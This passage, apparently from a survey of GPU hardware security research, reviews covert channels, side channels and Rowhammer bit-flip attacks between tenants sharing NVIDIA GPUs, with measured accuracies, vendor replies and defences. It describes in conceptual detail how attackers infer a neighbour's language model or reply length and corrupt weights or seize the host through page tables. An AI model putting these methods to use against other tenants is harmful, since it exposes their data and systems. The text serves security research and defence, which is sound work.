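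A sender that copied data to signal a one and stayed idle to signal a zero reached 6.8 kilobits per second, with an error rate of 3.3%. Miao and colleagues also used the bus to spy on a neighbour who was running a language model. The neighbour kept the model's weights in host memory and moved them to the GPU as each layer needed them, a technique for models too big for GPU memory. Models differ in size and in how they reuse weights, so each produces its own pattern of traffic. The attacker correctly identified which of twelve models the neighbour was running 93.75% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance.

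The choice of models weakens this result. All twelve were small, such as BERT and GPT-2, and would have fit in a single instance's memory. A tenant would normally leave such a model on the GPU, and Gu and colleagues point out that inference then produces very little PCIe traffic. Other devices on the bus also add noise. The attack is a realistic concern for tenants who keep weights in host memory, and perhaps for those who train models, since training moves much more data.

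For this side channel, the attacker read traffic volume from NVIDIA's monitoring library. An operator could presumably block that by restricting access to the library, but a tenant could still time its own copies, as the receiver did in the covert channel. Giving each instance a fixed share of the bus would remove the leak at its source but waste bandwidth whenever a tenant was idle. NVIDIA acknowledged receiving the team's report in February 2024, and the researchers record no further reply.

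### Memory barriers and the divided cache

Gu and colleagues tested the L2 cache, which NVIDIA does divide. In a conventional cache attack, the attacker fills part of a cache, waits, and then checks which of those entries the victim has displaced. On an H100 with MIG enabled, ordinary memory accesses in one instance never displaced anything in another, so the division defeats that kind of attack. The one exception was that whenever a program ended and the GPU destroyed its context, the L2 caches of all the instances were emptied. Most applications destroy their context only once, at the end, and the researchers thought the effect would be difficult to exploit.

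The researchers found a more useful effect in memory barriers, which are instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before its later ones start. They first noticed it when they ran NVIDIA's profiling tool on a program that only counted. The tool attributed about 2,000 cache requests to the program, and more than 30,000 when a neighbour in another instance kept launching GPU programs. Almost all of the extra requests were barriers that the counting program had not issued. The researchers' explanation is that a barrier in one instance triggers an operation in every instance's part of the cache.

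A tenant cannot normally use the profiler, which requires special privileges, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing. A neighbour's launches slowed memory reads by less than 1%, and random variation largely hid the difference when they used ordinary reads. One special type of read, for which they could find no official documentation, gave timings steady enough to reveal it.

Applications seldom issue these barriers themselves, but on the H100 every launch of a GPU program causes some. A single run of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, involves about 19,000 launches. An attacker in another instance can therefore track the timing of a neighbour's work.

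Gu and colleagues used this rhythm to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running. From three-second recordings, their classifier achieved an F1 score of 94%, a measure that combines false and missed identifications. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. They also identified which of five social networks a neighbour's program was analysing, with an F1 score of 98%. Both times, they had trained the classifier on recordings of the same candidates on the same machine. A company's private model would not be among the candidates, so an attacker could at best find that it resembled a public one.

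The attacker could also infer the number of tokens in a reply. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once and then produces its reply one token at a time. Launches come faster in the second stage, so the attacker can see when it begins and ends. Each token takes about the same time, so the attacker can work out the number of tokens from how long the stage lasts. For GPT-Neo replies of between 30 and 100 tokens, the attacker got the exact number 97.4% of the time.

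This is very precise, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The test used one small model that took roughly 0.06 seconds per token, and nobody else was using the GPU. The model also answered one prompt at a time (a batch size of one). When a server processes several prompts together, the attacker can still see a set of reply lengths but cannot reliably match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that a batch size of one is common on MIG, because services with many users need more hardware than an instance provides. That is plausible, though they give no figures on how people use MIG.

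The duration of the first stage can also reveal the length of the prompt, though this did not work well for Llama 3.2 1B, which processed its prompts too quickly. Together, the prompt and output lengths hint at the task but do not reveal any of the words. A summary, for example, usually has a long input and a short output.

Other tenants make the attack harder because the attacker cannot tell whose launches it is seeing. Gu and colleagues measured this with a covert channel based on the same effect. It carried 1.57 kilobits per second on a quiet GPU and 0.77 when two other tenants were launching programs 3,000 times a second. They report no similar comparison for recognising models or counting tokens. Other tenants probably disrupt those attacks more, because an unwitting victim does not repeat itself or adjust its signal to suit the attacker.

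The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, barriers still affected other instances, so two cooperating programs could communicate. But launching a GPU program did not cause a barrier on those chips, and the attacks on unwitting victims failed. They might still work against a program that frequently copies or frees memory, which does cause barriers. The Hopper generation, whose version of MIG NVIDIA designed to support confidential computing, leaks more in this respect than its predecessor. The researchers could not test MIG and confidential computing together because NVIDIA had not released the driver for that combination. The results were the same across the driver versions they tested, released between August 2024 and July 2025.

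Tenants can defend themselves by renting a second instance that issues barriers at random, which adds noise that hides the signal. They can also combine an application's many short GPU programs into a few long ones, but this takes a lot of engineering, especially when the short programs belong to a vendor's closed library.

Gu and colleagues told NVIDIA about the attack in June 2025 and, at its request, kept the findings private until October. NVIDIA gave them no details of any fix for Hopper, but said that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation, which makes the signal harder to separate from noise. That would weaken the attack but might not stop it, and the researchers did not test a Blackwell GPU.

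Gu and colleagues could not test the MI300X's Core Partitioned X-celerator because they had no AMD hardware, so they sent AMD their findings. After investigating internally, AMD told them it would publish a security brief advising customers to keep following established practices against side channels. AMD's reply does not establish whether the attack works on its GPUs. There appears to be no published independent test of AMD's partitioning, so the lack of results is not evidence that it is safer than NVIDIA's.

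### Page migration on Grace Hopper

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev and colleagues examined NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. GPU programs can use the host's memory directly, but the GPU's own memory is faster, so hardware counters record how often the GPU accesses each region of host memory. When a count reaches a threshold, the driver moves the page being accessed to the GPU, a process called page migration. MIG divides the GPU's memory among instances, but they all use the same small pool of counters and, when the tenants are in containers, the same driver.

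The counters provide one covert channel. When the pool is full, one tenant's accesses can push out another tenant's counter, and the second tenant's page then fails to move when it should. This channel carried 8.5 kilobits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. Using two groups of counters at once raised the speed to 15.5 kilobits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

A second covert channel relies on delays in the driver, which takes longer to move one tenant's page when it is busy with another tenant's requests. The channel reached 8.1 kilobits per second with a 4% error rate but worked in only about half of the runs, because the sender cannot fully control how busy the driver is. The researchers used a modified driver to discover how the counters work, but the attacks need only an ordinary user's privileges.

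They also used both effects to recognise what an unwitting neighbour was running:

| Victim's workload | Number of candidates | What the attacker observed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's sample GPU programs | 25 | Driver delays | 94% |
| Language models | 20 | Driver delays | 94% |
| The same language models, on another provider's GH200 | 20 | Driver delays | 72% |
| Benchmark programs running only on the host's processor | 25 | Driver delays | 89% |
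| Small GPU benchmark programs | 10 | Counters | 94% |

For the 72% figure, which is the most informative, the researchers trained their classifier on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on one at Lambda, a commercial cloud provider, with a different driver version. A real attacker would probably also have to practise on one machine and attack another. The drop from 94% suggests that recognition rates from a single machine are too optimistic, and this may apply to the H100 results as well. Still, 72% is far above the 5% expected by chance. The classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so the attacker would have to be watching at that moment.

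The test with the counters was more artificial because the researchers altered the victim programs to use host memory through the ordinary system allocator. Programs that don't do this leave no traces in the counters.

The result for the host's processor is surprising because those victims did not use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute it to a lock that Linux applies while a process changes its memory layout. But each process has its own lock, so this does not obviously explain how one tenant's program could delay moving another tenant's page. Some other shared resource could be responsible, and the measurements may be sound even if the explanation is incomplete.

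They also estimated how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. They sometimes call this the prompt length, but it includes both the prompt and the reply. The prompts had 8 to 18 tokens and the replies 9 to 128, so almost all of the variation came from the replies. The experiment used 20 prompts and one model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, with a batch size of one. The final test seems to have used new recordings of the same 20 prompts, which are easier to judge than new prompts. The model took around 0.3 seconds per token, five times as long as GPT-Neo in the H100 experiment. That should have made tokens easier to count, yet the estimates were much less exact, so the page-migration signal is probably less precise than the signal used in that experiment.

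NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it did not consider them a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the company's high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack does not require the attacker and the victim to share a physical NVLink connection. They argue that tenants on machines with several GH200 modules could still disturb one another through the driver and memory management.

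The researchers have the stronger argument about NVLink, because their attacks depend on shared counters and a shared driver. NVIDIA may have meant that customers who distrust each other should not share a GH200, but that would be hard to reconcile with its promotion of MIG to cloud providers. The word "coarse" fits the side channels, which can be used to identify a program from a known list or estimate the length of a reply, but not the covert channels, which can carry any data the sender chooses. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also describe a refinement that could count a victim's accesses to a region of memory to within 5%, but they have not used it to build an attack on a real application.

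Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose closing both channels by giving each MIG instance its own counters and separating the driver's work for different tenants. NVIDIA's vGPU software already separates the drivers, but it is not available on the GH200. Even where it is available, it might not be enough, because the delays could reappear in the manager that all the virtual machines share. They also cite *MIGraine*, by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, which reports a leak between MIG instances through page faults (requests for pages that are not yet in place), even when each instance belongs to a separate vGPU.

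## Timing experiments across virtual machines, time slices and linked GPUs

Only some server GPUs support MIG, so many tenants share hardware in other ways. Their programs take turns on one GPU, or each tenant gets a whole GPU in a machine that other tenants also use. Researchers have found leaks in both arrangements. As with the attacks on MIG, these leaks reveal something about what another tenant is doing but do not copy that tenant's memory.

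### Virtual machines that take turns on one GPU

In its time-sliced mode, vGPU never runs programs from two virtual machines at the same time, so an attacker needs a part of the GPU that keeps a trace of the victim's turn until the attacker's turn. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, February 2026) showed that the last-level TLB, which also leaks between MIG instances on the A100, keeps such a trace. The attacker fills the TLB on one turn and checks on the next how many of those entries the victim has displaced.

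The researchers preferred the TLB to the data cache because a time slice lasts for milliseconds, long enough for a program to overwrite much of the cache. They also found that programs under vGPU used the same virtual addresses every time they ran, even with the usual address randomisation switched on, so the same activity leaves a similar trace each time.

Their server had one NVIDIA A10, the model that cloud providers most often use for vGPU, and ran vGPU software from October 2024 with default settings. Each virtual machine had 8 of the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. The attacker controlled only its own virtual machine and did not need a bug in the vGPU software.

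In one test, the attacker identified with 91% accuracy which of 100 websites a Windows user was opening in the Edge browser. The attacker got 44 of the sites right in all 20 attempts, and most mistakes involved similar sites, such as outlook.com and live.com. Jin and colleagues trained their classifier on one virtual machine and tested it on another, which is closer to a real attack than using the same machine for both. But both machines ran on the same server, and the GH200 experiments suggest that accuracy would fall on a different server.

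The other test was a way to cheat at the video game Counter-Strike 2, in which players often hide behind walls to ambush opponents. The game does not draw an opponent whom the hidden player cannot see, but it probably does a little GPU work to decide whether to draw them. The attacker walked a character past a suspected hiding place and looked for a change in the hidden player's TLB activity. On each of four maps, only the correct hiding place out of six produced a change above the threshold. The test was small, with one hidden player per map, and the researchers had tuned the threshold for each map beforehand.

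Neither test involved an AI model. The attack might work less well on a neural network running through CUDA, because CUDA programs use larger memory pages than graphics programs do under vGPU. Each TLB entry therefore covers more memory, so a CUDA program uses the last-level TLB less often and may produce a weaker signal.

Jin and colleagues recorded TLB activity from virtual machines they rented on Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud, but did not attack anyone in a commercial cloud. They found very little background noise, and argue that the attack would therefore be easier in a real cloud than similar attacks on ordinary processors, which usually have more tenants. That may be right, but the TLB would also be quiet if nobody else was using the GPU at the time. The recordings do not show how the attack would perform with several busy neighbours.

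NVIDIA first asked the researchers to keep the findings private, then lifted the embargo in March 2025 after deciding that the issue was not a bug. It said that newer GPU architectures would isolate the TLB better, but the researchers did not test one. NVIDIA's decision is consistent with what it promises for vGPU, since the attacker reads no memory and causes no fault. Customers would be mistaken to assume that "isolation" keeps their activity secret.

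On existing GPUs, the complete fix is to empty the TLB at the end of every turn. Only NVIDIA can add this, because the vGPU software is closed. Every program would then have to look up its translations again at the start of each turn, which Jin and colleagues expect to be too slow for production use, though they did not measure it. Dividing the TLB would avoid that slowdown but, as with MIG, would require new hardware. In the meantime, tenants can hide their activity behind random memory accesses, or pause their work when they detect an unusual number of TLB misses.

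### What the length of a turn reveals

Emptying the TLB would not hide how long each turn lasts. The GPU limits the length of a turn, but a program that runs out of work ends its turn early, so turns vary in length. Kim, Lim and colleagues used these differences to identify what a neighbour was running (*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, USENIX Security 2026). The attacker repeatedly runs and times a small program that does no useful work. When the GPU interrupts that program to give the victim a turn, the measured time includes the victim's turn. The repeated measurements therefore show how the victim's turns vary.

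This attack does not need the two programs to compete for a cache, a TLB or memory bandwidth, so dividing those resources while the programs still take turns would not stop it. It also needs no special privileges.

The researchers tested three GeForce consumer cards, released in 2018, 2020 and 2022. The victim trained one of 20 image-recognition networks, and the attacker identified which one with an average F1 score of 94.4%. The score hardly changed when the victim trained on pictures the attacker had not practised with. Kim and colleagues call this "model recovery", but the term is too strong because the attacker learns only which of 20 public designs the victim is using, and nothing about the trained weights.

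They also identified which of 200 websites a person was opening in Chrome, with 92% accuracy. Turning on MPS removed the signal between two CUDA programs but did not stop this attack, because a browser's graphics work cannot run under MPS and still takes turns with the attacker's program.

Other activity on the GPU weakened the attack considerably. With one to three extra programs running, the average F1 score for recognising networks was 86% if the attacker had practised with the same number of extra programs, and 68% if the number was different. The worst case was 50%, well above the 5% expected from guessing. The attack also needs ordinary software on the victim's machine, and Kim and colleagues concluded that a malicious web page could not carry it out in practice.

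All of these tests took place between programs on one desktop computer, but the vGPU study suggests that the signal also exists between cloud customers. Jin and colleagues used their own virtual machines on the Azure and Vultr clouds to measure the length of other tenants' turns, which varied substantially. They used these measurements only to find out how the clouds schedule their GPUs. Neither team tried to identify a cloud neighbour's work from the signal.

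The variation comes from vGPU's default "best effort" scheduling, which Azure and Vultr appeared to use. Two other policies give each virtual machine an equal or a fixed share of time, and on Jin and colleagues' server both produced turns of almost constant length. Switching to either would probably weaken the attack, but it could leave the GPU idle whenever a tenant had nothing to run. It would not stop the TLB attack, because the TLB keeps its contents however long the turns are.

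For containers, Kim and colleagues suggest using Kubernetes to give each application the same number of replicas. They did not test this, and it may not work, because dividing time equally does not necessarily prevent a program from ending a turn early. Another proposal is to restrict the timing function that the attack uses or make it less precise, but the researchers expect attackers to find other ways to measure time.

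NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and said such leaks are hard to remove entirely without greatly reducing performance. It advised users doing highly sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing so that untrusted programs do not share a GPU. MIG should stop this particular attack because separate instances do not take turns, though it has other leaks. The advice does not help owners of the cards in the experiment, which do not support MIG. MIG was also unsuitable for virtual desktops at the time of the vGPU study, because its instances on GPUs such as the A100 and H100 could not run graphics.

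### NVLink and the caches of other GPUs

An operator can avoid both attacks by giving each tenant a whole GPU. But large models often need several GPUs, so servers connect them with NVLink, which lets a program on one GPU use the memory of another. Dividing up a single GPU does not separate the traffic on these links.

In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the first attack of this kind on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. They found that when a program reads another GPU's memory, the data go into the L2 cache of the GPU that holds the memory. An attacker can therefore reserve some memory on the victim's GPU and compete for its cache without running anything there.

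Two cooperating programs on different GPUs could exchange 3.95 megabytes per second in this way, with an error rate of 1.3%. That is about a thousand times as fast as the TLB channel between MIG instances, so sending a 14-gigabyte model would take about an hour instead of six weeks. Dutta and colleagues also used the cache to identify which application a neighbour was running and to estimate the number of neurons in one layer of a small neural network.

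The attacker must be able to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. Users who share a whole server can normally do this, but a tenant whose container or virtual machine includes only its own GPU should not be able to. The attack is therefore most relevant to universities and companies whose users share large machines. Blocking access to other GPUs' memory would stop it, but Dutta and colleagues consider this impractical because it would break nearly every program that uses several GPUs. They argue that MIG would not help either, since it cannot separate requests that arrive from another GPU over NVLink.

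Later work looked at traffic on the link itself. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) used congestion on NVLink to send 45.5 kilobits per second between two GPUs and to identify applications. Largely the same group extended this in *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), which tested a DGX-1 with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with V100 GPUs.

A link between GPUs can leak information about its users in two ways. A transfer takes longer when someone else is using the link, so its timing reveals their activity. Performance counters also record how much data each link carries so that programmers can tune their code, and some of them add up the traffic of every user on the link. In experiments, the timing channel carried up to 70.6 kilobits per second, with an error rate of 4.8%. The counter channel carried less than 2 kilobits per second because the counters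 are slow to read.

The researchers then tried to identify which of 18 programs a neighbour was running. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were neural networks being trained. The table gives the best F1 score from the three classifiers they tested.

| Machine | GPUs the victim used | Timing alone | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (P100) | 2 | 83% | 92% |
| DGX-1 (P100) | 4 | 88% | 95% |
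| DGX-1 (P100) | 8 | 82% | 91% |
| Google Cloud (V100) | 2 | 97% | 98% |
| Google Cloud (V100) | 4 | 89% | 89% |
| Google Cloud (V100) | 8 | 73% | 85% |

On Google's machine, recognition became harder as the victim used more GPUs, but the DGX-1 showed no such trend. The counters usually improved the results, though timing alone did far better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues also report a leak between virtual machines on Google Cloud. They rented one machine with four GPUs and created two virtual machines inside it, each with two GPUs. Because they set up the boundary between these virtual machines themselves, the test provides little evidence about the boundary Google puts between its customers.

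From one virtual machine, researchers read the counters of a GPU linked to a second virtual machine's GPUs. They used the counters to identify which of 50 cartoon characters the second virtual machine was rendering, with an F1 score of 89%. No data travelled over the link between the two virtual machines, and the researchers do not explain why its counters still reflected the second virtual machine's traffic.

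This attack depends on access to the counters. NVIDIA released a patch in 2019 that can restrict them to administrators, but a cloud customer usually chooses the driver in their own virtual machine and may run one without the restriction. An effective block would therefore have to be applied from outside the virtual machine, and it would deprive honest customers of a tool for tuning their programs. Blocking the counters would also not fully protect users on the same machine, since timing alone still identified the cartoon characters with an F1 score above 83%. Limiting how often a program can read the counters helps only partly, because at one reading per second the score was still above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing.

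The tested GPUs are old, with the P100 dating from 2016 and the V100 from 2017. Zhang and colleagues left the A100's newer NVLink, and the NVSwitch chips that connect larger groups of GPUs, for future work. No one appears to have published a repetition of either NVLink attack on an H100 or a Blackwell GPU. Newer links are faster and laid out differently, so the old error rates and recognition scores may not apply to them. The underlying causes could persist, because GPUs that work together still have to share memory and links.

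The NVBleed study records no response from NVIDIA. The company's reply to Nazaraliyev and colleagues implied that cloud providers do not let untrusted tenants share an NVLink. If so, an attacker in one customer's virtual machine would have no victim to observe over the link.

### Separate GPUs that share host memory

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, tested recent workstation and server GPUs with no link between them, including two Blackwell models. The attacker and victim use separate GPUs that access host memory through the same memory controller. The attacker times its own GPU's reads from host memory, which slow down when the victim's GPU is writing to it.

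The delay depends more on how many different memory pages the victim touches than on how much data it moves. The attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when the victim moved 4 gigabytes per second over a large region than when the victim moved data at the same rate over a small one. Song and colleagues attribute this to the IOMMU, which has to look up more translations when a GPU touches more pages, and whose page tables are in host memory. The signal disappeared when they turned off the IOMMU's translation and came back when they restored it. Leaving translation off would be a poor defence because the host would lose the IOMMU's protection.

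This carries only 20 bits per second as a covert channel, but it also lets an attacker see when a language model that keeps part of its data in host memory starts and stops writing a reply, and so estimate the reply's length. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the estimates ranked the replies by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect ranking). The attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy when refusals and answers had equal weight. Detecting refusals this way works only if they are reliably shorter than the model's answers.

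These figures overstate the attack's reliability. It failed on about a third of new victim processes because the attacker could not tell where one reply ended and the next began. It also needs a steady flow of data from the victim's GPU to host memory. A production setup that sent its data in bursts did not leak measurably. That setup used vLLM, a common program for serving language models, with LMCache, which stores a model's working data. The researchers detected the underlying signal between containers and between user accounts, but they ran the complete attacks only between processes and make no claim about virtual machines.

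Placing the two tenants on separate memory controllers reduced the delay to less than a nanosecond. This works on existing hardware, but it limits how many mutually distrusting tenants an operator can put on one machine. When the victim's software instead made its memory use look the same whatever it was doing, the attacker did no better than guessing.

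## Experiments that flip bits in GPU memory

Timing attacks let one tenant infer what another is doing but leave the other's data unchanged. Since 2025, researchers have shown that an ordinary GPU program can exploit Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips, to alter data it has no permission to write, including the page tables that determine which memory it can reach. In the most serious experiments, the program gained control of the whole host.

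### How Rowhammer changes a bit

Global memory consists of DRAM, the same basic technology as a computer's main memory. A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charges leak, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. To read or write a cell, the chip activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, cells in a neighbouring row can leak so much charge that their bits flip.

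Page tables cannot stop these bit flips, because the attacking program uses only its own addresses. The flipped bits may belong to another program or to the page tables themselves.

Researchers described Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory in 2014. Chips have since become more vulnerable as manufacturers packed the cells closer together. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites about 139,000 activations to flip a bit in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the later DDR4 and as few as 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh, which detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed it.

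Rowhammer is an imprecise way to change data because only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and their locations vary from chip to chip. An attacker therefore has to find weak cells in memory they control, then get the system to store valuable data in one of them. Much of the work in the GPU attacks went into the second step.

### What error-correcting code can repair

ECC is the main defence on GPUs that support it. It stores extra bits, called check bits, with each block of data (for example, 16 bytes). These ensure that any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four places. If one bit flips, the result differs from the original in one place and from every other valid combination in at least three, so the GPU restores the nearest valid combination, which is the original.

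If two bits flip, the result may be equally close to several valid combinations. The GPU can detect the error but cannot determine the original data, so it reports an uncorrectable error. If three bits flip, the result may be one bit flip away from a valid combination that is not the original. The GPU then treats the damage as a single flipped bit, "repairs" a fourth bit that was correct, and passes on the wrong data as valid. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

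NVIDIA has not published the ECC scheme it uses for GDDR6, the memory in many of its graphics and workstation cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the errors they caused that the scheme stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data and works as in the example. The details must differ somewhat, because eight check bits are one too few to guarantee that ECC detects every double error in 128 bits. But the errors in their experiment mostly followed the example's pattern, including a case in which three bits flipped and the GPU then flipped a fourth.

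### GPUHammer and the damaged models

Data-centre accelerators such as the A100 and H100 mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips next to the processor, but all the bit flips in the experiments described here occurred in GDDR6 memory.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU. They tested an RTX A6000 workstation card, a laptop version of the RTX 3080 and an A100. On each GPU, they tested four banks (sections of a memory chip's rows) for about 30 hours per bank. The A6000 produced eight flips in total, and the other two produced none.

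Eight bit flips were enough to ruin a neural network. The researchers' models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, five bits of which form an exponent that sets the number's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit from zero to one multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01, for example, becomes about 655 and overwhelms the effect of the weights around it.

They tried four of the flips on five standard image-recognition networks. Two of the flips hit the damaging bit, and each reduced accuracy to 0.12% or less on every network. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. The networks were doing about as well as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two flips hit less important bits and had almost no effect.

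These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts, each of which damaged a different weight, so they make the attack look slightly more reliable than it was. With one of the flips, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of a network's accuracy. All 50 attempts took about half an hour. None of the flips hit the damaging bit in networks with 32-bit weights, though the researchers expected to find one that did by searching more memory.

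The attacker was an ordinary user who shared the A6000 with the victim by time-slicing. ECC was off, and the victim's software used a memory manager, common in machine learning, that reuses freed memory immediately. The researchers did not test the attack with CUDA's standard memory allocation, which waits longer to reuse memory. They also could not choose which weight to damage or control what the damaged network would do. An owner would probably notice quickly that a model had stopped working, although that might still be too late for a safety-critical system.

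The attack mattered mainly because it let one tenant change another's memory on a commercial GPU without any fault in the page tables. It did not reveal any of the victim's data.

### NVIDIA's first advice and the cost of ECC

NVIDIA responded with a security notice on 9 July 2025, according to a news report quoted in Nussbacher's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025). The company acknowledged the attack on an A6000 without ECC and advised customers to turn ECC on. The advice covered workstation and data-centre products from the Volta generation to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. NVIDIA wrote that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), and did not claim that all of these products were vulnerable.

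This was good advice at the time, because every flip in the experiment was a single bit that ECC would have repaired. But GDDR6 cards keep ECC's check bits in a reserved part of global memory, which takes up about 6% of capacity, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. *GPUHammer* also found that ECC reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and made machine-learning programs run 3% to 10% slower. Because of these drawbacks, ECC is off by default on such cards, and many consumer cards do not offer it.

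With a 10% slowdown, a company running AI models needs roughly 11% more GPUs to do the same work. That is a noticeable expense, but a small one compared with giving every tenant a separate GPU.

### From page tables to the host

At the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, three teams presented attacks that flipped bits in page tables instead of model weights. NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in global memory, where their bits can be flipped like those of any other data.

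Each entry in a page table records the physical location of one page. If a bit in that location flips, the program's address maps to a different physical location. The new location is usually useless to the attacker, but if it holds another page table, the program can rewrite its own address translations and so read or write anything in global memory. The entries also record whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. A program that controls them can therefore direct the GPU to the host's memory as well, where only the IOMMU can block the access.

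Hu and colleagues carried out such an attack on an A6000. An ordinary user's GPU program could read and write all of the GPU's and the host's memory, giving it full control of the machine. They also found a better way to produce flips, averaging 129 per bank compared with two in *GPUHammer*. With so few flips, the earlier team could have searched for days without finding one in a useful position.

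The same study was the first to test many cards, 25 in all, from NVIDIA's Ampere generation and the later Ada generation. Nearly all of the A6000s were vulnerable, which ruled out the possibility that the Toronto group's result, from a single A6000, was due to a faulty card.

Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, extended the attack to the GeForce RTX 3060, a popular desktop card, and found more than 1,100 bit flips. They corrupted a page directory, a higher level of the page table that points to the lower levels, and then gained root (administrator) privileges on the host. Tom's Hardware, in *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, reports exactly 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000.

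Both attacks could reach the host's memory only because the IOMMU was off. An enabled, correctly configured IOMMU would have blocked access to the host, but not to the rest of the GPU's memory. The Tom's Hardware article states at one point that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", which reverses the condition. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), a computer's firmware settings usually leave the IOMMU off by default. Tom's Hardware attributes this to compatibility problems.

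### GPUBreach and the IOMMU

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), also used an A6000 with ECC off, but it worked with the IOMMU on. The GPU driver must share some of the host's memory with the GPU so that the two can communicate, and the IOMMU correctly lets the GPU write there. The driver trusted the data in this memory. By corrupting that data, the researchers made the driver write out of bounds in the operating-system kernel, which gave them root privileges.

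So this attack needed flaws in both the driver and the memory chips. NVIDIA could fix those driver flaws with new software, but the attacker would still control the GPU's memory and could look for others. The IOMMU cannot check whether the driver safely handles what the GPU writes.

The researchers also showed what an attacker could do without leaving the GPU:

- They stole secret keys from a program that used cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, while it shared the GPU with the attacker by time-slicing.
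- They changed one branch instruction in the GPU code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Image-recognition networks that used the library fell from as much as 80% accuracy to 0%.
- They read a language model's weights from global memory.

The change to cuBLAS is harder to detect than the damage in *GPUHammer*, because an owner who checked the model's weights would find nothing wrong. It is also more reliable, since it affects any model that uses the altered code. But the theft of weights differs more from the timing attacks, none of which read another tenant's memory.

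The researchers' attack on the host did not require a second tenant. Any program with ordinary access to the GPU could try it, even on a single-user workstation. The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack on 11 November 2025, and later told Google, AWS and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice, and Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty.

They did not test vGPU or passthrough. With passthrough, an attacker who took over the driver should gain control of only the virtual machine running that driver, not the host. This would still matter if several users or containers shared the virtual machine, but it would matter much less to a cloud provider whose customer already had administrator rights there.

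### GPUThor and error correction

All of these attacks relied on single bit flips, so turning on ECC would have stopped them. The Toronto group then tested how much protection ECC gave. Their GPUThor attack, presented in November 2026 at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, hammers memory much more intensely than the earlier attacks.

The researchers first measured it with ECC off on four Ampere workstation cards. They tested four banks on each card, about half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte on the others, and scaled up the results.

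| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Pieces of 16 bytes with two flips | Pieces with three flips | Time to control the host, GPUHammer's method | Time to control the host, GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

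The times are for an attack like GPUBreach, run once with the old method of producing flips and once with the new one. They include the search for a useful flip, which had taken most of the time. Even the old method needed only seven minutes on the A5000, so that card was already at serious risk before GPUThor existed.

Lin and colleagues state that GPUThor produces 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks. Both figures compare the A5000 with the A6000s used in the earlier studies, and the A5000 is more prone to flips. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor produces about 7,200 times as many flips as *GPUHammer* and 150 times as many as *GDDRHammer*. These gains are still large, and they bring the GPU close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that they cite for the best attack on ordinary DDR4 memory.

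More flips also mean more of the closely spaced flips that defeat ECC. Three of the cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let its customers turn ECC on, so the researchers could run the ECC test only on their own A6000.

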